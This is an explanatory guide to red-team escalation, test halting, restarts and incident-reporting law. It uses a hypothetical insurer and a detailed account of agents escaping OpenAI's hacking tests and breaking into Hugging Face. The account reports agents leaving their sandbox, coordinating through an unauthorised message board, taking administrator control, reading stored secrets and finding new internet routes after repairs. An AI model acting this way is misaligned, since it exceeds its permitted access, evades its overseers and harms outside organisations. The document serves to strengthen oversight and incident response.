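The escalation path in a red-team policy sets out which events staff must report, to whom, how quickly, and what happens if nobody answers. A monitor that detects an agent leaving its scope helps only if the warning reaches someone who can stop the test. OpenAI staff saw the first warning signs almost eight weeks before responders began to stop the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in.

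### What an escalation path needs

Escalation starts with triggers, which are events a tester must report even if they seem unimportant. Like a stop condition, a trigger should be something the tester can observe, such as "the agent reached a system that is not on the list", because a tester who sees only a small part of a problem will often misjudge how serious it is.

The severity level determines the time limit, which should run from when somebody first sees the event. If it runs from when a grader confirms the level, a finding can wait ungraded for days without anyone breaking a rule. Testers who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one until someone has graded the finding.

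Each level needs one named decision-maker who can be reached by phone, and a deputy. A mailing list of 12 managers is worse than a single name because each manager can assume that another will reply. The policy also needs a default action that takes effect automatically if neither person answers in time. For a serious event, the default should be to halt the test, so that it doesn't continue just because nobody was available.

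The right to halt a test should be separate from the right to restart it. People need to be able to halt a test quickly, on suspicion alone, but the policy can reserve restarts for fewer people because a restart can wait until somebody knows what went wrong.

### A four-level ladder for the insurer

On the insurer's escalation ladder, a second member of the control team could deputise for the team's lead, and an executive with no stake in the launch could deputise for the sponsor.

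| Level | Trigger | Time limits | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minor | A rude or confusing reply | Log it the same day; decide within a week | Control team lead | The finding stays open and testing continues |
| 2. Moderate | A false statement about a customer's cover; refusal of an honest claim | Tell the red-team lead the same day; decide within two working days | Control team lead | The finding goes to the sponsor |
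| 3. Serious | The test copy orders a wrong payment or reveals a made-up customer's data, but the live agent's settings would prevent this | Phone the control team within an hour; decide within one working day | Sponsor | Testing pauses |
| 4. Critical | Any stop condition; any serious fault that the live agent probably shares | Phone the control team within 15 minutes; decide within an hour | Sponsor | Testing pauses and the live agent can no longer make payments |

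A stop condition halts the test immediately, so the hour allowed at level 4 is for the remaining decisions, such as what to do about the live agent. These time limits are internal to the insurer and separate from the legal deadlines for notifying regulators.

If three findings within 30 days seem to have the same cause, the insurer should also treat them as one finding at the next level up. Otherwise, staff can handle each small warning correctly and never notice that the warnings are related.

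Some warnings will come from the company that supplies the model. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, tells customers that if OpenAI's monitor blocks a request, they should stop further actions in that conversation, not retry automatically, and preserve the records. Setting up an alert does not stop the customer's own software. If the insurer's agent runs on a model with this monitoring, a block should count as at least level 3, even during a test in which a tester's email may have caused it.

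Suppose that at 10:40 on the third day of the test, a tester's email gets the copy to send €1,900 to a stranger. The money goes to the dummy bank account, so the event is within scope and no stop condition applies. The tester saves the evidence and phones the control team lead at 10:48, then calls the deputy when the lead doesn't answer. The deputy notices that the amount is below the live agent's €2,000 limit, so a fraudster could probably do the same thing today. The deputy sets the level at 4, and the decision is due at 11:40, an hour after the tester saw the payment.

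The sponsor is on a flight and the second executive doesn't answer the phone. At 11:40 the testers pause the test, and the control team disconnects the live agent from the payment system. The agent still reads claims, but employees have to make the payments. The head of claims objects that 60 customers will get their money a day late. The delay matters, but the insurer can apologise for a late payment more easily than it can recover money from a fraudster.

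The sponsor lands at 14:30 and lets testing on the copy resume. The live agent may again pay into bank accounts the insurer has used before, but a person approves payments to new ones. The next day, the security officer puts the live mailbox's spam filter in front of the copy. Nine of 50 similar emails get past it, so the finding stays at level 4 until the head of claims has a fix and the testers have tried to defeat it.

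The default worked here because the control team already had the access needed to disconnect the agent. The insurer should check that this access works before the test begins.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that had escaped from OpenAI's hacking tests broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives the dates when staff noticed something wrong.

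| Date | What staff saw | What followed | What a written trigger could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using an unauthorised message board, and forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July incident still did not know about the message board | A report to a named person the same day |
| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop | A halt, unless a named person signed for continuing |
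| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Responders opened a security incident and made repairs; testing resumed on 7 July | A search for earlier warnings before the restart |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later | A halt first and an investigation afterwards |

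In May, only one internal team knew about the sighting. OpenAI has apparently not said which team it was or whom the team told. The agents were in training, when agents often cheat. Most of this cheating consists of simple shortcuts such as looking up answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), so the team may have taken the sighting for another example. If a rule had required every case of forbidden internet access to be reported to a named person, the team would not have had to judge how important this one was, and that person would have received the June alert as a second warning.

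The June decision is harder to excuse, because the responders understood much of what was happening. They had traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. They probably let the run continue because the agents' task was to hack things, so the link to a known test seemed to explain the alert. But an authorised test can still go beyond its scope, so a responder needs to check both whether the activity comes from a test and whether the test plan allows it.

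Halting the run on 27 June would have cut off agents that had gained administrator access the evening before and went on using it until 4 July. It might not have protected Hugging Face, because when testing resumed on 7 July, after repairs, agents found a new way onto the internet within about a day. A halt in June would have helped most if OpenAI had used the time to read the agents' messages and find out what they were doing.

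Responders quickly took the damaged service offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. The leaders in charge then made the mistake of letting the tests resume after repairing only the flaw they knew of. They did not know about the message board, although OpenAI's own responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May. Before approving the restart, the leaders could have asked every team that used the service whether it had seen anything odd, and could have had someone search the earlier alerts.

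The last delay shows why a company should halt a test before it can fully explain what happened. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, in OpenAI's systems. By comparison, the UK's AI Security Institute ended all its runs within about an hour of its alert.

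The model behind most of the damage kept running after ExploitGym ended. OpenAI reported on 23 July that everything running on that family of models was off, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. To carry out an order to stop a model everywhere, a company needs a list of where the model is running.

### Hindsight and the limits of the outside review

On-call staff in June didn't know which of their alerts would matter, though the important ones are easy to pick out now. Outsiders can't tell how many similar alerts the staff correctly dismissed that month, so it would be unfair to call them careless. If their advice could keep the run going without anyone more senior having to accept the risk, it is fairer to criticise that process.

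OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter article from the same day says they "should have". "Should" seems right for June, when responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but less clearly right for May, when a team had seen one agent misbehave.

Outside investigators have not checked this part of OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They did not set out to assess OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies, or to confirm OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also redact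 non-public information.

The review is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't show whether OpenAI's staff responded reasonably or whether the new rules will work. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked for deeper investigations in which independent researchers can interview staff. Interviews could establish whether the on-call staff in June lacked information or lacked the authority to stop a run. Better alerts would fix only a lack of information.

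### OpenAI's revised protocol

OpenAI announced four changes to its incident response plan in the August report. It is writing severity-based triggers for attempts to bypass a boundary or another company's security controls, and for unauthorised coordination between agents. The May sighting and the June alert would both have met these triggers.

A new escalation protocol will cover warnings from employees as well as from automated monitors. The protocol could have helped the team that saw something in May, if its members had known that it applied to them.

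OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response. The agents' behaviour involved more than one specialism. A security engineer might see a software flaw to repair, while a researcher who studies model behaviour might see agents that will look for the next flaw. The July repairs dealt with the first flaw, but the agents then found another.

For its fourth change, OpenAI wants to specify who can pause an activity, isolate a system, arrange to notify affected organisations and approve a restart. If these rules had been in place in June, the on-call staff would have known whether the decision was theirs.

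Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the most severe alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. A dangerous agent could still act for an hour without anyone missing a target, because OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a concern, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to assess it.

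OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so replaying the incident is an easy test of those monitors. An earlier alert also does not stop a run if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June.

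The first published incident under the new rules occurred on 20 September, when an agent in training reached an outside chatbot over the internet. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went out about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If this alert was in the most severe class, the 30-minute rule called for a pause about two hours earlier.

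Detection and paging both worked that day, so measuring only the time to acknowledgement would have made the response look successful. An acknowledgement shows that someone has seen the alert, but not that anyone is acting on it. The insurer should record when the test actually stopped. Before each exercise, it should also trigger any automatic stop once and check that it halts every part of the test.

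OpenAI responded to the September incident by pausing all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central tool, built since then, that tracks every job in which a model produces output across the company's research systems and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the tool fails, the models stop too. This design addresses the automatic stop that failed in September and the model version that responders overlooked in July. Because the tool acts within 35 seconds, nearly all of the delay in stopping a model will come from people deciding whether to use it.

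OpenAI has also changed its reporting. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, add that the company was introducing a new process for raising safety issues internally. By late October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), four automated layers of monitoring came before a human response.

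OpenAI does not appear to have published its final severity triggers or said which roles can make each decision. Outsiders can therefore judge its alarms and shutdown mechanism better than the chain of people who handle a warning between the two, which is where the June warning failed.

### False alarms and missed ones

Halting a test is worthwhile even when most alarms are false, as long as a halt costs much less than the harm it might prevent. Suppose a halt costs the insurer €2,000 in lost work, and a leak of customer data would cost €200,000. If halting would prevent the leak, it pays off whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 2,000 / 200,000, or 1%. The insurer would therefore break even if 99 of every 100 halts were false alarms.

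This calculation leaves out how 99 false alarms affect the people who answer them. They learn to ignore the alarm and may dismiss the hundredth in seconds. Reviewing alarms also takes time. In an earlier period of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts that needed human review, according to LLMBase. None reached the highest severity level. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take 500 hours. OpenAI estimates that automated monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

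Making each halt cheaper is better than raising the threshold, which would let more real problems through. The insurer can pause one conversation or one tester's account instead of the whole exercise, and save the state of the test so that nobody has to start again. If a pause then costs €200 instead of €2,000, it is worthwhile at a 0.1% chance of a leak.

Many of OpenAI's 1,000 alerts came from deliberate red teaming. A company can reduce the number by telling its monitoring staff which activity belongs to a test, but it should give them the test's scope as well as its name. Giving only the name is dangerous, because a link to a known test probably made the June alert look harmless. Staff who know the scope can expect an attack on the insurer's test copy and still treat an attack by the same agent on the mail host as an emergency.

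False alarms are easy to count, but wrongly dismissed alerts stay hidden because people rarely recheck them. The policy should require anyone who dismisses an alert to record their name, their reason and the evidence. At levels 3 and 4, a second person should have to agree before the alert is closed, because graders often disagree about harm even when they have plenty of time, and someone on call in the middle of the night has very little.

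For lower levels, a second person can check a random sample of dismissals. If 5% of all dismissals are wrong, a sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 50 has about a 92% chance. As in grading, the reviewer should read the evidence before seeing the first person's reason. When the reviewer finds a mistake, the insurer should look for other dismissals with the same reason, such as "It was only a test."

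### Who may halt a test

Any tester should be able to halt the whole test without asking permission. The tester usually sees the problem first, and an agent keeps acting while the tester looks for someone senior.

A tester should not need permission to halt a test, but should phone the control team straight afterwards. The argument for letting the red-team lead decide is that the lead knows the whole plan. Something that alarms a tester may be a planned part of the exercise, and a halt can spoil a run that took days to prepare. These are good reasons for a prompt call, but if the test uses a copy of the system, a mistaken halt wastes some hours of work.

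In Toyota's factories, any worker can pull a cord or press a button to call a team leader, and the line stops if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches a fixed point. OpenAI's 30-minute rule works in a similar way. A delay makes sense for a loose car door, which won't get worse in the next minute, but an agent can do a lot of damage in that time. A stop condition should therefore halt the test immediately, and a grace period is suitable only for ambiguous alerts.

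No study seems to have compared red teams in which anyone can halt a test with those in which only the lead can. The interviews with Chinese testers suggest that a formal right to halt a test may not be enough when the boss wants a particular result. A contractor who expects to lose the next job will not halt a test that the sponsor is eager to finish. The policy should therefore give anyone who halts a test in good faith the same protection as a tester who refuses a task.

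Halting a test can also protect a product from bad results. For example, the managers of the Chinese weather forecaster ordered a stop after the attacks had succeeded. The insurer's head of claims should be able to halt the test, because he may be the first to recognise a real customer's name. But if he halts it, the control team lead should check the reason the same day, and the final report should list the attempts that the halt prevented.

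The right to halt a test should not automatically include the right to disconnect the live service. Customers rely on the claims agent, and disconnecting it can delay money that someone needs for rent. A tester who thinks the live service is at risk should call the control team. Any member of that team may disconnect the agent at once if real money or data is leaving. Otherwise, the sponsor has the hour allowed by the escalation ladder to decide.

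A company can also authorize software to halt a test. OpenAI's long-term aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. An automatic stop doesn't depend on someone being alert or willing to annoy a manager, but it can fail silently, as OpenAI's did in September. The insurer could reduce that risk by giving the test copy a connection that expires every hour unless a control team member renews it. The test would then end even if the monitor broke or everyone was away.

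### Why a restart needs higher approval

A mistaken restart can do more harm than a mistaken halt because it can send an agent back into someone else's systems and cause damage that can't be undone, whereas a halt only wastes time and can be reversed the same afternoon. The company has more time to consider a restart than a halt, but it also faces more pressure to make the wrong decision, because everyone waiting for results wants the test running again.

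Letting a test continue after a trigger is the same decision as restarting it, so it should need the same approval. If on-call staff can approve continuing but only an executive can approve a restart, the staff have an incentive never to halt a test. Under this rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could still have recommended in June that the run continue, but it would have stayed paused until someone authorized to restart it agreed.

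The insurer can base the approval needed to restart a test on why it was halted. If the alarm turns out to be false, the control team lead can restart the test within minutes and note the reason. If something did go wrong, whoever signed the test plan has to approve the restart. After an incident, the executive with no stake in the launch should sign as well. The tester who called the halt should be able to add an objection that both approvers must read.

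The approver should also see evidence that the repair works, not just a description of it, because OpenAI's repairs in early July closed the route that staff knew about but left others open. Someone should try to reproduce the problem, first by the old route and then by any other they can think of. OpenAI did something similar when it turned observed failures of an internal model built for long tasks into new tests, and it found that better results on those tests went along with safer behaviour in use. The approver also needs a list of earlier warnings from other teams.

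A restart can happen in stages. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its paused research jobs one by one, and some resumed while others waited for further changes. The insurer could likewise allow emails without attachments on Monday and hold back the type of attachment that caused the problem.

The main objection to these rules is that they delay work. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and it says this greatly delayed its research. A slow restart can also make people reluctant to stop a test. If a tester knows that stopping it will delay the team by three days, she may wait for more evidence while the agent carries on. The insurer can look for this problem in its own records by comparing how long it took to recognise each false alarm with how long the test was stopped. If the team usually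 recognises a false alarm in 20 minutes but waits two days for a signature to restart, the restart rule needs a faster route for false alarms.

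## When a finding must be reported outside the company

Companies do not have to report most findings to outsiders. Reporting laws apply to actual harm or to a few kinds of dangerous event, so a fault found in a sealed test usually creates no legal duty to report. If a test does harm outsiders, the AI laws of the EU, California and New York may require the developer to tell the authorities. Their incident-reporting rules do not require anyone to tell an organisation that an agent broke into its systems, so a red-team policy has to cover that notification.

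### Authorities

The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline for the first report | Does it apply today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally yes, but with little practical effect before December 2027 |
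| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes |
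| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No, from 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 of the AI Act covers systems such as those that screen job applicants. It has applied since August 2026 but has little effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Once the reporting duty takes effect, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident. Engineers should therefore save a copy of the system before repairing it.

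Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Code of Practice sets deadlines for doing so. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the time allowed for the first report starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and that report can be incomplete. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 also binds companies that have not signed it.

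California and New York use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
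- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

A hacking test is designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests would probably not cover a model that also deceived the people monitoring the test.

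New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the state's frontier AI law closer to California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, but the reporting deadlines still differ. New York gives developers 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation does not extend the deadline. California gives them 15 days from discovery, according to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million in California, and in New York up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

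### One incident under all three laws

Suppose a large developer is testing in March 2027 how well a model can hack. The model was trained with more than 10^26 operations and is already sold in Europe and the United States. Someone has left a test machine connected to the internet, and the model, acting as an agent, breaks into a German hospital's computer systems and copies patient records.

If nobody is hurt, the developer has five days to report the cyberattack to the European Commission's AI Office. It probably doesn't have to report the attack to California or New York, because there are no injuries and the damage is far below $1 billion.

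Suppose the attack also shuts down the emergency department and a patient dies in a diverted ambulance. The developer must report to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. In the EU, the deadline is five days for the breach and ten for the death, but only two if the shutdown counts as serious and irreversible. If other patients are still in danger, New York and California also require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The developer's policy should therefore require the first report by the shortest deadline and updates by the later ones.

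EU reporting duties are less certain for an unreleased model. The AI Act does not apply to testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether that exception covers an agent that leaves a sealed test, because the agent has reached the real world but nobody planned a real-world test. The code expects companies to manage risks throughout development, so a cautious signatory would report the incident.

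The incidents of summer 2026 caused no known deaths or injuries, so the two state laws would probably not have required reports unless the developers had identified the kind of deception on the list. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that neither the testing firm Irregular nor its customers had said publicly whether they told regulators. When the UK's AI Security Institute discovered its own incident, it briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

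US agencies have since published voluntary guidance with a much lower threshold. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers any case in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's controls, even if nobody is hurt. It recommends coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public. A developer could use this definition as its internal trigger and then check which laws also apply.

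### What binds an ordinary company

Very few companies train models large enough for the state laws to apply. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as developers publicly known to be above the threshold. The insurer rents its model rather than training one. Its claims agent also seems to fall outside the EU's high-risk list, which includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance but does not mention paying claims.

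General laws still apply. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell the data protection authority about a personal data breach within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people concerned without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a longer deadline and a higher threshold, so counsel should check the current text.

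EU financial firms must also report major computer incidents to their supervisor under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. The first notice is due within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it. In the United States, every state has a breach notification law, and listed companies must generally disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material.

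Suppose the insurer's testers find real patient files in the test copy at 10:00 on Tuesday. If one employee saw one file, the risk may be low enough that the insurer only has to record the breach. If the agent sent 10,000 diagnoses to the model's supplier, the insurer may have until 10:00 on Friday to notify the authority. It can send what it knows by then and add the rest later. The test plan should name who decides whether to notify, because little time is left if counsel first hears of the breach on Thursday.

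### People and companies affected by a test

Data protection law covers people whose personal data is exposed, but a company whose server an agent entered may have no right to a warning under any AI law. It still needs one because it may not have noticed the intrusion and may still be using a stolen password. The insurer could promise to phone any affected organisation within 24 hours of identifying it, even if the cause is still unknown. Anthropic sent its notices three days after identifying its first three incidents.

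A useful warning tells the recipient when the agent was active, what it reached, what it changed, and which passwords or keys to replace. It also names someone who can answer questions at night. If lawyers worry that the warning reads as an admission of fault, they can keep it to facts. A delay that lets the damage grow would probably look worse in court than an early warning.

Some affected parties are hard to find. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that a harmful package from Anthropic's model was public for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. In such a case, the tester should ask the platform that hosted the package to pass on a warning.

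### Makers of faulty software and models

When testers find a flaw in another company's product, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the two agree on a date, and neither publishes details until the maker has released a fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. A deadline puts pressure on a slow maker, and the initial secrecy protects users while the maker works.

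This suits a flaw in the insurer's email software but works less well for the AI model, because the developer may never be able to repair a model fully. Suppose a certain style of email makes the agent ignore its payment rules in 30% of attempts, and the developer retrains the model until the rate falls to 3%. A fraudster who sends 50 independent emails still has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Publishing the exact wording after the retraining would give criminals a working method.

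The same wording may work on other developers' models. The insurer may not be able to check, because those developers' terms may forbid such tests. If it tells only its own supplier, and the supplier publishes the finding, the other developers' customers are exposed without warning. The risk is greater with downloadable models, because nobody can recall the copies people already have.

It is better to warn in stages, because keeping the fault secret until it is fully repaired would leave customers unprotected indefinitely. The insurer first sends its supplier the exact wording, the model version, and the number of attempts and successes, so that the supplier can reproduce a fault that appears only sometimes. The supplier then tells its business customers what kind of attack works and how to limit the damage, for example by having a person approve payments to new accounts. After 90 days the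 insurer may publish the type of attack and the remaining failure rate, but it withholds the wording for as long as it works.

In computer security, coordinators pass one report of a flaw to many manufacturers. Longpre and other researchers proposed a similar centre for AI flaws in 2025. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, share information about vulnerabilities under an agreement, but insurers and independent testers do not belong to the group.

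### Other developers and an evaluator's other clients

A testing firm that uses one environment for several clients can pass the same mistake to all of them. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked Irregular on 7 August whether any companies were affected besides the three publicly known, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that the firm could not "go into further details". OpenAI had acknowledged that one of its models got online through an Irregular test and compromised a website with the same name as the intended target. Irregular also listed Google as a customer, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, but this is not evidence that the fault affected Google.

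Irregular published its own account later in August, writing that the incident involved "a few of our customers" and that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". This suggests that every affected client had already come forward, but Irregular did not clearly state that there were no others. The firm did not say how many incidents there were in total, and said its audit was still under way. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that nothing in the account was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

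According to the account, affected parties had received notice, but it does not specify when or from whom. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). In August, Irregular had promised a white paper on safe testing, which it does not appear to have published by early December.

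Irregular had reason to be cautious, since naming a client could break a contract or expose a company that was still warning its own victims. But a firm can warn its clients without naming any of them, by telling everyone who used the environment that machines were online between two dates and that they should search their logs. The insurer's contract should require such a warning within 24 hours, whether or not the evaluator has found harm in the insurer's own tests. The evaluator can also publish how many clients it has warned and how many have finished checking.

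### The public

The public may learn little from the mandatory reports because California and New York exempt them from public records requests. Both states will publish anonymised summaries each year, California from January 2027 and New York from January 2028. Anyone who wants details of a particular incident depends on the company or journalists.

A company that harms outsiders during a test should publish an account after those people have had a chance to protect themselves, and within a fixed period such as 30 days. The Record contrasts Irregular's post with the UK AI Security Institute's report, which named the models, gave the number of actions and the detection times, and promised an independent review. Readers can compare those details with later evidence. A minor finding from a sealed test doesn't need a public notice, and publishing hundreds of them would make the important ones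 harder to find.

### Staff whose warnings are rejected

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator in his spare time. In December 2023 he reported that he could get around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind it. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. By his account, he then posted an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and deleted the letter after Microsoft's lawyers told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general.

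In March Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, and to Microsoft's board. CNBC reported that the tool had produced sexualised images of women in violent scenes and pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to add warnings and an adult age rating.

Microsoft replied that it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its internal channels so it could check his concerns before he made them public. It had said in January that his techniques did not get past the safeguards in its own image tools. After CNBC's report, it blocked several of the prompts.

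Microsoft's argument for checking a claim first is sound, but Jones had reported internally before he went public. He and the company disagreed about whether the safeguards worked, and a third person could have tested them. The insurer's policy could have a tester outside the product team repeat the test and send the employee a written answer within ten working days. If the employee still disagreed, the board member who hears ethics appeals would decide.

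The policy must not require people to use this route before they contact an authority. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, lets people go straight to an authority. It also protects contractors and former staff. It protects disclosures to the press only in narrower cases, such as imminent danger or a failure to act on an earlier report.

California's SB 53 is weaker for red teamers. The Institute for Law & AI explains that any employee can report a violation of the law, but only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Contractors and staff of outside evaluators are generally not protected. The penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages. Even if SB 53 had existed at the time, it would probably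 not have helped Jones, whose concern involved nowhere near 50 deaths and no violation of SB 53.

Company policies can go further. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, published in 2024, offers an anonymous hotline, forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to the authorities. Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of its safety policy also forbids retaliation. Outsiders can't see how the companies treat people who rely on these promises. The insurer should extend its own promise to contractors and ask its internal auditor to check a year later whether anyone who raised a concern lost work or pay.

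### Independent investigations and confidentiality

After the Hugging Face break-in, METR called on AI companies to log every case of serious agent misbehaviour and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these investigations should establish how the agents behaved, including whether they deceived people or worked together. They should also trace the behaviour back to training and assess whether the planned remedy would remove the cause.

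Investigators would need to run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter ones first to establish basic facts.

Companies have good reasons to limit this access. Training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets, transcripts can contain working attacks or victims' data, and staff may speak less freely if a future opponent in court could read their words. METR also has an interest in the outcome, since it would be an obvious choice to do the work.

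These reasons support limiting what investigators publish and where they work, but not excluding them. Investigators can read sensitive material on the company's own computers and publish their conclusions without the details. New York's law offers a model for the redactions. It requires developers who remove information from their published safety documents to describe the kind of information removed and the reason, as far as the need for secrecy allows.

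Outside review can also improve a company's own work. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth incident while preparing for METR's review. This is only one case, and a second internal search might have found the same transcripts, but nobody had a reason to reopen the files until METR was going to read them.

If a test harms a customer, the insurer's board could hire a firm that had no part in the test, give it two weeks to investigate, and publish the firm's main conclusions. The insurer cannot fully investigate the model's training and does not need to. The model's supplier would have to investigate why the model behaved as it did, so the supply contract should require the supplier to cooperate and share its findings.

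## Which records to keep and for how long

Anyone who investigates a test months later depends on the records the company kept. The law rarely requires a company to keep full transcripts of a red-team test, and data protection law often gives it reason to delete them, so the company has to set most retention periods in its own red-team policy. It should set them before an incident, because a deletion rule written afterward looks like an attempt to hide evidence.

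### The records of one exercise

| Record | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and approvals | Every version of the test plan, the advice on it, signatures and dates | Showing what testers had permission to do |
| System version and settings | Model version, instructions, filters, tools and network settings, checked daily | Repeating the test later |
| Transcripts and network logs | Every prompt, reply and action, including failed attacks; every connection to another system | Establishing what happened |
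| Findings | Evidence, severity level, each grader's original grade, and dismissed findings with the reason | Checking the grades |
| Deviation log | Each departure from the plan and its effect on the results | Deciding which results count |
| Escalation record | Who told whom, at what time, and when the test actually stopped | Finding where a warning got stuck |
| Repairs and retests | What engineers changed, and the attempts and successes afterwards | Showing whether the repair worked |
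| Release decision | The decision, the remaining risk and the person who accepted it | Holding a named person to account |

A company can spot-check dismissed findings only if it keeps records of them. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

The insurer needs network logs as well as settings because the settings show only what engineers intended. Anthropic later explained that the July search that missed its fourth incident relied on an AI agent to find the relevant runs. A complete log of outside connections might have let the company select runs by what the machines had done.

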